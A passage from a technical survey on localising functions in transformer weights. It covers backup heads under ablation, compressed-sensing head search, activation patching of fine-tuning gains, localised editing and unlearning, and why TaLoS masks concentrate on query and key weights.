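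### Backup components can hide necessity

In a toy model, head A writes 2 to the residual stream, and a later head B writes $\max(0, 1 - a)$, where $a$ is what A wrote. The model answers correctly when their total exceeds 0.5. Normally B writes 0. If we remove A, B writes 1 and the answer is still correct. Removing B alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time removal makes both heads look irrelevant. Although B can do the task alone, its weights also have zero sensitivity, because small changes to them leave its output at zero.

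Real models behave similarly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that knocking out one attention layer increases the effect of another. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation in a well-studied GPT-2 Small example. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model predict "Mary" over "John". The margin between the names is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

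Gong and colleagues also proved that scores computed separately for each component of the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof covers gradient-based scores, including sensitivity. Their method first removes the three main heads, then ranks the remaining heads by how much this increases the effect of removing each one. It ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

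*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the compensating components are already active before the removal and counteract the component they later seem to replace. Suppose a component adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later one subtracts a third of that. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the GPT-2 Small example fitted this pattern. Whether the compensating components are dormant or active beforehand, the effect of removing a component understates its contribution.

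One practical check is to remove the selected components and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found no strong, compact backup, though the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

When performance does drop, the size of the drop needs a baseline. For a selected set $S$ and a random set $R$ with the same number and types of components, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define

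$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(R \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}.$$

If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 60% without $R$ and 20% without $S$, necessity is 0.5. The selected heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary for five of six tasks. But removing the components selected for other tasks did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. A component can be necessary for a task simply because nearly everything the model does depends on it.

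Finding information about a task in a component is even weaker evidence that the component matters to the task. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) identified the internal coordinates from which a simple classifier could best read a skill, then replaced their values with averages. The model's accuracy on the skill did not change in any of 32 cases.

### Compressed sensing for attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads that are necessary for a particular ability. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Choosing five heads one at a time, and retesting after each choice, takes 5,120. Compressed sensing needs far fewer evaluations because it removes many heads at once and then infers which ones the ability depends on.

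Each run $i$ removes a random subset of heads by setting their outputs to zero. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if run $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_j$ be the change in accuracy that removing head $j$ causes. The method models the accuracy $y_i$ as

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $\varepsilon_i$ covers noise and interactions between heads. With fewer runs than heads, many values of $x$ fit the data. Bair and colleagues therefore use the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |x_j|$. The penalty drives most of the estimates to zero.

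Suppose a model has six heads and 80% accuracy. Accuracy falls to 40% when we remove heads 1, 2 and 3, and also when we remove heads 3, 4 and 5. It stays at 80% when we remove heads 1, 4 and 6. Either head 3 contributes 40 points, or heads 2 and 5 contribute 40 points each. The Lasso selects head 3, because the penalty is then proportional to 40 instead of 80. This reasoning is sound if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

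With 100 runs on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40.6 percentage points, averaged over three repetitions, but lowered the average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the drops were 60.5 and 1.0 points. Localisation was less consistent for writing code, where the loss ranged from 6.9 to 49.0 points across six models. Removing the Llama heads found with GSM8K also cut accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so these heads matter beyond one dataset.

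These heads perform a step the task needs, but they depend on processing elsewhere. In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, and performance was poor.

The exact list of heads is less reliable than the accuracy drop. With 100 runs, the top five heads included on average only a third of the top five found by testing heads one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for most of the effect, and removing only those two lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points. The additive model can also underestimate the importance of a head that has a backup, because removing that head affects accuracy only in runs that also remove the backup.

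Some heads in the first two layers were necessary for almost every task. Removing one of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 81.3 points on mathematics and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues filtered such heads out of their task-specific lists. Their experiments can't show which individual projections matter, because zeroing a head's output removes the contribution of its Q, K, V and O weights together.

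### Tests of sufficiency

How strict a sufficiency test is depends on what happens to the rest of the model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a mild version for subject–verb agreement that keeps all the other components running. A component counts as sufficient if copying its activations from a sentence with one subject into a matching sentence with another shifts the predicted verb toward agreement with the first subject.

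*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) applies a harsher test, keeping only a chosen set of components at the position where the model makes its prediction. A search found that eight components out of 46,080 could reproduce a prediction. The comparison with other ways of choosing eight components covers only the 115 predictions for which the search succeeded. Random components reproduced none of them, and the components with the largest individual contributions reproduced only 7%. Most calibrated masks also rank weights one at a time, which this result suggests can miss a small set that works well together.

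Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, tested which components carry the improvement from fine-tuning in Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks. Asiaee fine-tuned all the model's weights separately on GSM8K, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and on PubMedQA (biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe). Asiaee then ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same input and copied the activations of a set $S$ of components from the fine-tuned model into the base model.

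Write $f_0$ for the base model, $f_e$ for the fine-tuned model and $P_S$ for the patched one. The score $\psi$ is the average log-probability that a model gives to each token of the reference answer, including the marker that ends the text. Recovery is the improvement from patching, and dividing it by the improvement from fine-tuning gives a share:

$$\text{Rec}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(P_S) - \psi(f_0)\big], \qquad \rho(S) = \frac{\text{Rec}(S)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(f_e) - \psi(f_0)\big]}.$$

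Asiaee ranked the components by how much of the fine-tuning gain each one recovered, then patched the top ones simultaneously. Five components recovered 93% of the gain on MMLU and 103% on PubMedQA, where the patched model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned one. On GSM8K, five recovered only 34%, and sixteen recovered 69%.

The MMLU and PubMedQA figures are weak evidence of subject knowledge. The end-of-text marker accounts for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 62% on PubMedQA. After fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU was 23.9%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the PubMedQA model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. The changes in the five components mostly affect how the model formats and ends its answers.

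Recovery also differs from what a restore mask measures, because patching copies activations instead of weights. A component's activations can change because its inputs from earlier layers have changed, even if its own weights have not. The components whose activations change most are also not necessarily the ones responsible for the gain. On PubMedQA with the larger Pythia-1.4B, patching the five components with the largest activation changes lowered the score below the base model's by an amount equal to 71% of the gain, while patching the five chosen by recovery regained 94% of it.

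### Locating a function and training there

If a few components carry a skill, training there might seem the best way to teach it. Asiaee tested this with LoRA adapters on Pythia-410M. Most of the adapters covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of the model's 24 blocks, and the methods differed only in how they chose the blocks. A further option covered every block at a lower rank. For each budget, all the adapters had exactly the same number of trainable parameters, from 393,216 to 4,718,592. The table gives the average loss on test questions, where lower is better:

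| Blocks adapted | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the heads with the highest recovery | 1.310 | 0.727 | 1.18 |
| Random | 1.278 | 0.730 | 1.19 |
| Largest weight change in full fine-tuning | 1.278 | 0.739 | 1.23 |
| Largest activation difference between task and other data | 1.299 | 0.733 | 1.22 |
| All blocks, lower rank | 1.227 | 0.727 | 1.30 |

Choosing blocks by recovery gave the worst result on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, its advantage over random blocks was smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison is an imperfect test of localisation because Asiaee chose blocks by their attention heads, even though MLP blocks ranked among the most important components.

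A bound in the same paper explains how good localisation can fail to help. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected loss and $\tilde\theta$ are the weights of a model with a local adapter, then

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde\theta) \le \mathcal{R}(\theta_{\text{ft}}) + L\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}).$$

Here $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and fine-tuned models, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the distance between the outputs of the adapted and patched models, and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. Finding the right components makes $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ small. But patching inserts activations that are already computed, whereas an adapter has to produce them with the few weights it can train, so $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ may stay large.

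Researchers had found a similar gap when editing facts in language models. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restores the original activations at one place, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer recovers. Some editing methods used it to choose which MLP layers to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers were good places to edit whether or not tracing located the fact there.

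In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ruled out tracing errors as an explanation by controlling where the model learned the facts. They taught a model facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the rows in its MLP down projections. They then tried to make it forget these facts by training either the same rows or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, they found no significant difference between the two choices in how well the model forgot those facts while retaining others.

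Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found in *LACUNA* that forgetting may last longer when unlearning is restricted to the weights that store the information. They planted personal details of invented people in known individual weights. The strongest existing unlearning method suppressed the answers well, but its changes singled out those weights barely better than chance. A simple method restricted to the correct weights suppressed the answers about as well, and fewer email addresses resurfaced after further training on other people's details. It showed no such advantage for numerical details such as phone numbers. The two methods used different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

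Localisation helped more in *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removed knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text. Training the MLP layers that ranked highest in causal tracing worked better than training lower-ranked or random ones. But tracing was misleading for choosing between attention and MLPs, because attention also had a strong tracing peak, yet training it barely removed the knowledge.

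### Which claim each mask can support

A mask supports a claim only when building or using it includes the matching test. The last row covers using any mask in reverse, by removing the selected weights and keeping the others.

| Mask | Claim it can support | Claim that needs another test |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by sensitivity | Small changes in these weights affect the output strongly (or weakly, if the mask selects low scores) | The task fails without them |
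| Selected by size of change | Fine-tuning with this optimiser moved these weights furthest | Their changes produce the skill |
| Update mask | Training these weights is enough to learn the task; they are a good place to train if they beat random masks of the same size | Ordinary fine-tuning stores the skill there |
| Restore mask | The changes in these weights are sufficient when the rest are at their pretrained values | The skill disappears if only these weights are reset |
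| Pruning mask | These weights are sufficient with the rest at zero | No other set of weights could do the task |
| Learned mask | These weights are sufficient under the replacement used in the search, if the same search fails on an untrained model | The selected set is the only one that works |
| Any mask, with the selected weights removed | These weights are necessary, if removing random sets does less damage | They can do the task alone, or serve only this task |

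## Why one calibrated mask selects query and key weights

The claim that Q and K matter more than V for task arithmetic comes from Iurada and colleagues' work on TaLoS (Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning). TaLoS uses an update mask to fine-tune a model on one task while changing its behaviour on other tasks as little as possible. It is intended for people who each fine-tune the same public model on private data and then share their task vectors. Adding several of these vectors to the pretrained model can cause task interference, where the changes for one task worsen performance on another.

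TaLoS tries to avoid this by training only the weights to which the pretrained model's output is least sensitive. Almost all of these weights are in Q and K. The implications for Q and K depend on why TaLoS selects insensitive weights.

### Why TaLoS trains the least sensitive weights

Ideally, each task vector would change the model's output on inputs from its own task and nowhere else. Let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the inputs of task $t$, and let $f$ be the log-probability that the model gives to an answer. Then for any scaling factors $\alpha_s$,

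$$f\Big(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_s \alpha_s \tau_s\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t, \\ f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks.} \end{cases}$$

Researchers call this property weight disentanglement. For small changes in the weights, the output is approximately linear in the task vectors:

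$$f\Big(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_s \alpha_s \tau_s\Big) \approx f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \sum_s \alpha_s\, \tau_s^{\top} \nabla_\theta f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

Each task vector adds one term. On a photograph from the car task, the term for that task should remain and the terms for all other tasks should be zero. Iurada and colleagues therefore require that

$$\tau_t^{\top} \nabla_\theta f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}_{t'} \text{ with } t' \neq t.$$

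Some earlier methods fine-tuned a linearised version of the model, for which the approximation above is exact. Iurada and colleagues point out that linearity alone does not make the unwanted terms vanish.

Suppose that, on an image from another task, the gradient for two weights is (0.5, −2). A task vector of (0.4, 0.1) satisfies the constraint, because 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0. But finding such a vector requires data from the other task, which the person fine-tuning the model does not have. If the gradient were (0.01, −0.02), almost any small task vector would nearly satisfy the constraint, and (0.4, 0.1) would shift the log-probability by only 0.002.

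TaLoS therefore looks for weights whose gradients are close to zero. It scores each weight by its diagonal Fisher information on the data for task $t$ and trains the weights with the lowest scores. This protects other tasks only if the same weights also have low scores on those tasks. Iurada and colleagues checked this by pruning the weights and by comparing masks between tasks.

They also derive a bound on the interference. If the mask selects $k$ weights, training moves none of them by more than $\mu$, and none has a gradient larger than $\eta$, then

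$$\big|\tau_t^{\top} \nabla_\theta f(x,\, \theta_{\text{pre}})\big| \le k\,\mu\,\eta.$$

Their version is looser, with $k^2$ in place of $k$. Setting $\eta = 0$ would prevent interference but also learning. The method has to accept weights with small effects and rely on many of them adding up.

For example, suppose the mask selects a million weights with gradients of size 0.001, and training moves each by 0.001 in the direction that favours the correct answer. Each change raises the log-probability by a millionth, so together they raise it by 1. On an image from another task, the signs of the gradients may be unrelated to these changes. Most contributions then cancel, and the log-probability changes by only about 0.001. The signs seem to matter in practice too. When Iurada and colleagues combined TaLoS vectors with TIES-Merging, which resolves sign conflicts between task vectors, the combined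 T5-Small model's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.5%, slightly below the pretrained model's.

But the cancellation in this example does not depend on low sensitivity. If the gradients were a hundred times larger, the weights could move a hundredth as far and both totals would be the same. In a perfectly linear model, low sensitivity reduces a weight's effect on every task, including the one being learned.

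Real transformers are not linear, but low sensitivity may help keep their linear approximation accurate during fine-tuning. Iurada and colleagues argue that the loss is flat in the directions of the low-sensitivity weights, so the gradients barely change as these weights move. To check this, they applied each finished task vector to the model's linear approximation and compared its accuracy with that of the real fine-tuned model. The accuracies were close for most image tasks, but not for traffic signs or the two digit datasets. LoTA, which trains the weights that move furthest in a trial run, behaved less linearly.

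### How calibration changes the network it scores

TaLoS calibrates its mask on about a tenth of the training data. To estimate the Fisher scores, it samples one answer per example from the model's own predictions. Each round uses about ten batches, after which TaLoS drops the weights with the highest scores. Four rounds were enough for good results, or about 5,120 examples at the batch size of 128 used for images.

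TaLoS multiplies the weights that drop out of the mask by a small number such as 0.01, so from the second round on it computes the scores on an altered network. By the fourth round of a calibration to 90% sparsity, about 82% of the weights, the ones that scored as most sensitive in earlier rounds, are at a hundredth of their pretrained values.

This damping can reinforce an early difference between matrices. Q and K affect a head's output only by changing how it mixes the value vectors. If most of V drops out in the first round, the value vectors shrink to roughly a hundredth of their size. Other things being equal, the gradients of Q and K shrink by the same factor, and their Fisher scores, which are squared gradients, shrink by a factor of ten thousand. Q and K would then look even less sensitive than they are in the pretrained model. Iurada and colleagues report no comparison with a mask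 from a single round, so it is unclear how much this effect contributes to the final pattern.

### Results on image and language tasks

For the image experiments, Iurada and colleagues used three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ in the size of the image patches, and ViT-L/14 is larger. The eight tasks were recognising car models, textures, land use in satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, aerial scenes, general scenes and house numbers. For the language experiments, they used three sizes of T5 on seven tasks: three on question answering, one on paraphrases, one on choosing the end of a story, and two on identifying what a pronoun refers to.

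In task addition, they fine-tuned a model separately on each task, scaled all the task vectors by one factor chosen on held-out data, and added them to the pretrained weights. They then measured the combined model's average accuracy. The main alternatives were full fine-tuning, linearised fine-tuning, LoTA and L-LoRA. L-LoRA was designed for task arithmetic and trains linearised low-rank adapters on Q and V.

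| Accuracy after task addition (%) | Pretrained model | Full fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning | L-LoRA (Q and V) | LoTA | TaLoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.72 | 71.25 | 76.70 | 78.00 | 64.94 | 79.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.83 | 72.85 | 80.01 | 80.61 | 79.11 | 82.60 |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.47 | 86.09 | 88.29 | 87.77 | 87.66 | 88.37 |
| T5-Small | 55.70 | 65.04 | 64.13 | 60.29 | 64.21 | 65.04 |
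| T5-Base | 53.51 | 74.20 | 74.69 | 68.76 | 74.31 | 75.93 |
| T5-Large | 51.71 | 75.37 | 69.38 | 72.10 | 75.84 | 79.07 |

TaLoS had the highest accuracy on every model except T5-Small. There, it tied with full fine-tuning in this table, and some methods for merging finished models did about as well or slightly better. TaLoS beat LoTA by almost 15 points on ViT-B/32, but LoTA did unusually badly on that model. On ViT-L/14, LoTA came within 0.7 points of TaLoS, and linearised fine-tuning came within 0.1.

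TaLoS also interfered less with other image tasks before any vectors were added together. When ViT-B/32 was fine-tuned to recognize car models, its accuracy on general scenes was 90% of the original level after full fine-tuning, 6% after LoTA and 101% after TaLoS. TaLoS still interfered in some cases. Training on handwritten digits with it cut accuracy on house numbers to 60% of the original level, although both tasks involve reading digits.

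This low interference may be partly because TaLoS sometimes learns less. Accuracy at recognising car models rose by 17% of its original value with TaLoS and by 31% with full fine-tuning. Iurada and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off of this kind, which becomes negligible in larger models. Learning individual tasks less well can raise a method's normalised accuracy, which divides the combined model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. On ViT-B/32, TaLoS scored 90.73% by this measure, L-LoRA 86.08% and LoTA 74.37%.

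This matters most for T5-Small. TaLoS and full fine-tuning both reached 65.04% absolute accuracy, but TaLoS had a normalised score of 97.22% and full fine-tuning had 87.98%. Full fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 51% of its original value on the paraphrase task and by 23% on QuaRTz, one of the question-answering datasets, while TaLoS had raised it by 21% and 2%. So the TaLoS vectors lost less accuracy when combined, but they had also gained less from fine-tuning.

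Each task negation test subtracted one task vector while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on an unrelated control task. TaLoS lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy on the target tasks from 47.72% to 11.03%, compared with 11.20% for linearised fine-tuning, 17.29% for L-LoRA and 21.09% for LoTA. Accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, fell from 63.26% to 60.69%.

Making the language models forget a task was harder. On T5-Small, TaLoS reduced target accuracy from 55.70% to 39.64%, full fine-tuning reduced it to 43.06%, and L-LoRA barely changed it. Iurada and colleagues found that language tasks interfered with one another less than image tasks did, whichever method was used. The benefit of training the least sensitive weights is therefore clearest for images.

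### The mask pattern

Iurada and colleagues show the TaLoS and LoTA masks at 90% sparsity for ViT-B/32, calibrated on images of car models, and for T5-Small, calibrated on QASC, a set of school science questions. The table gives the share of each matrix that the masks select in one block of each model. T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the answer. The T5 figures come from the self-attention layer and MLP of a decoder block.

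| Share selected (%) | Q | K | V | O | MLP up | MLP down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, first block: TaLoS | 98 | 74 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| ViT-B/32, first block: LoTA | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| T5-Small, decoder block: TaLoS | 31 | 27 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| T5-Small, decoder block: LoTA | 3 | 3 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The decoder block has another attention layer that reads the encoder's output. There, TaLoS selects 37% of Q and 25% of K, while LoTA selects 13% to 16% of each projection. LoTA's mask is much more scattered overall, and in T5's self-attention the share of V it selects is five times the share of Q or K. Someone who looked only at LoTA's mask might conclude that V is more important than Q or K.

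In their conference talk, Iurada and colleagues say that the TaLoS pattern repeats in all blocks. This must refer to the concentration in Q and K, since the exact shares cannot be the same everywhere. Q and K make up a sixth of the weights in a ViT-B/32 block, so a mask that selects a tenth of the model can cover only about 60% of the Q and K weights. If it selects a larger share of them in the first block, it has to select a smaller share in others.

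The pattern also makes training faster, because whole matrices can stay fixed. On ViT-L/14, the forward and backward passes of a training step took 0.19 seconds with TaLoS and 1.22 seconds with full fine-tuning.

### The argument for Q and K

From this pattern, Iurada and colleagues suggest that Q and K generally "play a more significant role in task arithmetic than V". They contrast this with L-LoRA, whose choice of Q and V they call arbitrary. Their argument is strongest when "a significant role" means that Q and K are good places to train if one wants to add or subtract the result later:

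1. A useful task vector changes the output on its own task and leaves other tasks alone.
2. Changes to weights that have low sensitivity on all tasks disturb other tasks little.
3. When TaLoS ranks the weights of the whole model together, the least sensitive ones lie mostly in Q and K, although no rule in the method favours these matrices by name.
4. Training these weights is usually enough to learn a task.
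5. The resulting task vectors combine better than those from L-LoRA, which trains V but not K.

Iurada and colleagues found that accuracy after task addition improved as sparsity rose to 90% and then fell slightly. At 75% sparsity on ViT-B/32, at least a third of the selected weights must lie outside Q and K, because these matrices are too small to hold them all. The improvement at higher sparsity therefore suggests that leaving out these other weights helps, though higher sparsity also reduces the number of trainable weights.

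Only the comparison with L-LoRA is directly relevant to K versus V, but the two methods differ in several ways. TaLoS uses sensitivity scores to choose individual weights and trains them in an ordinary model, while L-LoRA trains low-rank adapters in a linearised model without using sensitivity scores. Any of these differences could explain the 1.67-point gap on ViT-B/32.

A simpler experiment suggests that excluding V is not essential. In *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained Q, K, V and O without a mask on the same eight image tasks. On ViT-B/32, the combined model reached 78.37% accuracy, 8.37 points above their figure for full fine-tuning. TaLoS gained 8.42 points over full fine-tuning in its own experiments. By normalised accuracy, the gains were 10.4 points for attention-only training and 13.8 for TaLoS. TaLoS also gained more on ViT-B/16, but attention-only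 training gained more on ViT-L/14.

Jin and colleagues also trained larger parts of ViT-B/32:

| Trained parameters | Average accuracy on single tasks (%) | Accuracy after task addition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 89.55 | 78.37 |
| Attention weights and biases | 89.48 | 77.71 |
| Attention and MLP weights | 88.95 | 76.52 |
| Attention and MLP weights and biases | 89.43 | 77.80 |

Accuracy was 77.80% even when training included the MLPs and all these biases, compared with 70.00% for full fine-tuning, so most of the improvement did not come from restricting training to attention or, more narrowly, to Q and K. These experiments show that a method can train V and still produce task vectors that add well, but they don't compare Q and K with V.

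### Whether Q and K carry the task

TaLoS selects the weights whose small changes affect the pretrained model's output least, so a mask that selects Q and K weights suggests that the model performs the task elsewhere. Iurada and colleagues describe the selected weights as task-generic, in contrast to the task-specific weights that LoTA selects. They also found that setting the least sensitive tenth of the weights to zero barely changed the pretrained model's accuracy.

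One of the selected parameters shows how misleading the stronger reading can be. CLIP's attention layers add a bias $b$ to every key, which changes the product of a query and a key to

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + b) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b.$$

The extra term $q_i \cdot b$ is the same for every token $j$, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax. The key bias therefore has no effect on the output. Its sensitivity is exactly zero, so the TaLoS rule should rank it first, and the mask for the first block of ViT-B/32 does contain one complete bias vector. Training the key bias cannot change the model's output, so its presence in the mask is no evidence that it matters, although Iurada and colleagues suggest that biases "seemingly play a crucial role for function localization" in this model.

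Unlike the key bias, Q and K can change the output, and the fine-tuned models show that they can learn. TaLoS keeps the weights it does not train fixed, so its changes to Q and K are sufficient for everything the model learned about the new task. This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning stores the skill in Q and K, or that the pretrained model used them for it. Training only the biases of RoBERTa-base was also enough to learn a task, even though full fine-tuning did not store that task in the biases.

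### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The TaLoS experiments combine two choices: training Q and K, and training weights with low sensitivity. Iurada and colleagues report no run that trains all of Q and K, only V, or a random selection within Q and K. These and a few related experiments would help to tell the two apart:

| Weights to train | What the result would help to establish |
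|---|---|
| All of Q and K | Whether choosing individual weights improves on choosing whole matrices |
| Random weights in Q and K, as many as TaLoS trains | Whether low sensitivity matters within these matrices |
| The most sensitive weights in Q and K, as many as TaLoS trains | Whether Q and K work well even when their weights affect many tasks |
| The least sensitive weights in V, as many as a mask restricted to Q and K | Whether low sensitivity is enough without Q and K |
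| L-LoRA on Q and K | Whether replacing V with K helps when the training method stays the same |

If training random weights in Q and K worked as well as training the ones the TaLoS mask selects, the individual scores would add nothing beyond the choice of matrices, and researchers could skip calibration. This is a realistic possibility because a random update mask kept 80% of the performance in Panda and colleagues' instruction-following experiment.

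If instead the least sensitive weights in V worked as well as those in Q and K, low sensitivity would be the better explanation, and Q and K would matter only because they contain more such weights. The comparison would need a sparsity above 90%, because V makes up only a twelfth of a ViT-B/32 block and so cannot supply a tenth of the model's weights. At 95% sparsity, a mask confined to V would cover about 60% of V's weights.

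Training only V would help test whether Q and K are better suited to task arithmetic, even without sensitivity scores. The claim would gain support if training V produced task vectors that interfered more than those from training an equal number of randomly chosen Q and K weights, at similar accuracy on each separate task. The accuracies would need to be similar because task vectors from a model that has learned little usually interfere little.

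## Why query and key scores are low, and how they depend on the way weights are written

TaLoS scores each weight by the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, and almost all of its lowest scores are in Q and K. The softmax inside attention can produce much of this pattern in any transformer, whatever the task. The scores also depend on how computation is split between paired matrices, so Q, K, V and O can rank in opposite orders in two models that give identical outputs for every input.

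### How softmax weakens the effect of queries and keys

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose values are the single numbers 1 and 0, with attention $p$ on the first. The output is then $p$. If $\Delta$ is the first token's score minus the second's,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial \Delta} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial v_1} = p.$$

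Q and K affect the output only through the score difference $\Delta$, while V affects it through the values. At $p = 0.5$, the output changes at a rate of 0.25 with $\Delta$ and 0.5 with the first value. At $p = 0.99$, the rates are 0.0099 and 0.99, so the value has a hundred times the effect. When a head puts almost all its attention on one token, small changes in the scores barely change its output. Sensitivity scores square the gradient, so a hundredfold gap becomes ten-thousandfold.

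The gradient with respect to the score difference also depends on the size of the values. If the first value were 100 instead of 1, the output at $p = 0.99$ would change at a rate of 0.99 with respect to either the score difference or that value. Softmax therefore makes small Q and K gradients likely but does not guarantee them.

With more tokens, the output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Fan (2026), in *Q-First*, gives its derivatives:

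$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial v_j} = a_j, \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o).$$

The attention weights add up to one, so moving every value by the same amount moves the output by that amount. Raising a token's score changes the output $o$ only to the extent that the token's value $v_j$ differs from $o$. When nearly all the attention is on one token, that token's value almost equals the output and every other token's weight is close to zero, so changing any score has little effect. Fan adds that the effect of the scores also disappears when attention is spread out, because $v_j - o$ goes to zero, but this requires the values to be similar. In the two-token example, the scores have their largest effect when attention is evenly spread.

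### From scores to weight gradients

The gradients of the weight matrices follow from these derivatives by the chain rule. Let $o_i$ be the mixture of values for token $i$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j\Big)^{\!\top} g_i,$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_i x_i^{\top} \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i)\big)\,(k_j - \bar k_i),$$

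where $\bar k_i = \sum_j a_{ij} k_j$ is the average key that token $i$ attends to. The gradient of V contains an average over the attended tokens. The gradient of Q contains a covariance: it is large only if the attended tokens differ in both their values and their keys, and if those differences go together. For two tokens with values 1 and 0, the covariance is $p(1-p)(k_1 - k_2)$, which brings back the factor from the first example. The gradient of K has the same form, with the token vectors $x_j$ in place of the keys and the query $q_i$ in place of $x_i$.

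Each term for Q also contains three token vectors, because the values and keys are computed from token vectors. If the attention weights stay the same, doubling the size of every token vector doubles the derivative of the attention output with respect to V but multiplies the derivative with respect to Q by eight. Shrinking every vector to a tenth of its size reduces V's derivative to a tenth and Q's to a thousandth.

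Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, studied unequal gradients to explain why plain gradient descent has trouble training transformers. They derived upper bounds on the derivatives of a head's output with respect to V and Q. V's bound is largest and Q's is smallest when, and only when, attention is one-hot, meaning that every token puts all its attention on a single token. K's bound behaves like Q's. With two tokens, as the attention weight on one of them rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the part of V's bound that depends on attention rises from 0.71 to 0.99, while the corresponding part for Q falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

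V's gradient can be small even when its upper bound is high. But when attention is one-hot, Q's upper bound is zero, so Q's gradient must be zero too. This happens at the first token of every text in a causal language model, because that token can attend only to itself and its query has no effect.

Tomihari and Sato also measured the gradients of Q, K and V in each layer of two pretrained models. The gradients of V were typically larger, as earlier studies had found. The difference was greater in RoBERTa, a language model, than in a vision transformer, whose attention was more evenly spread. This agrees with the theory, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for the cause. The weights that TaLoS selects in CLIP's image model are also in Q and K. If attention is spread out there as well, nearly one-hot attention cannot be the whole explanation.

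### The Hessian of an attention layer

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the Hessian for a single self-attention layer. This Hessian has two parts. The first comes from products of first derivatives and, for the usual training losses, corresponds to the Fisher information. The second depends on the second derivatives of the layer's output.

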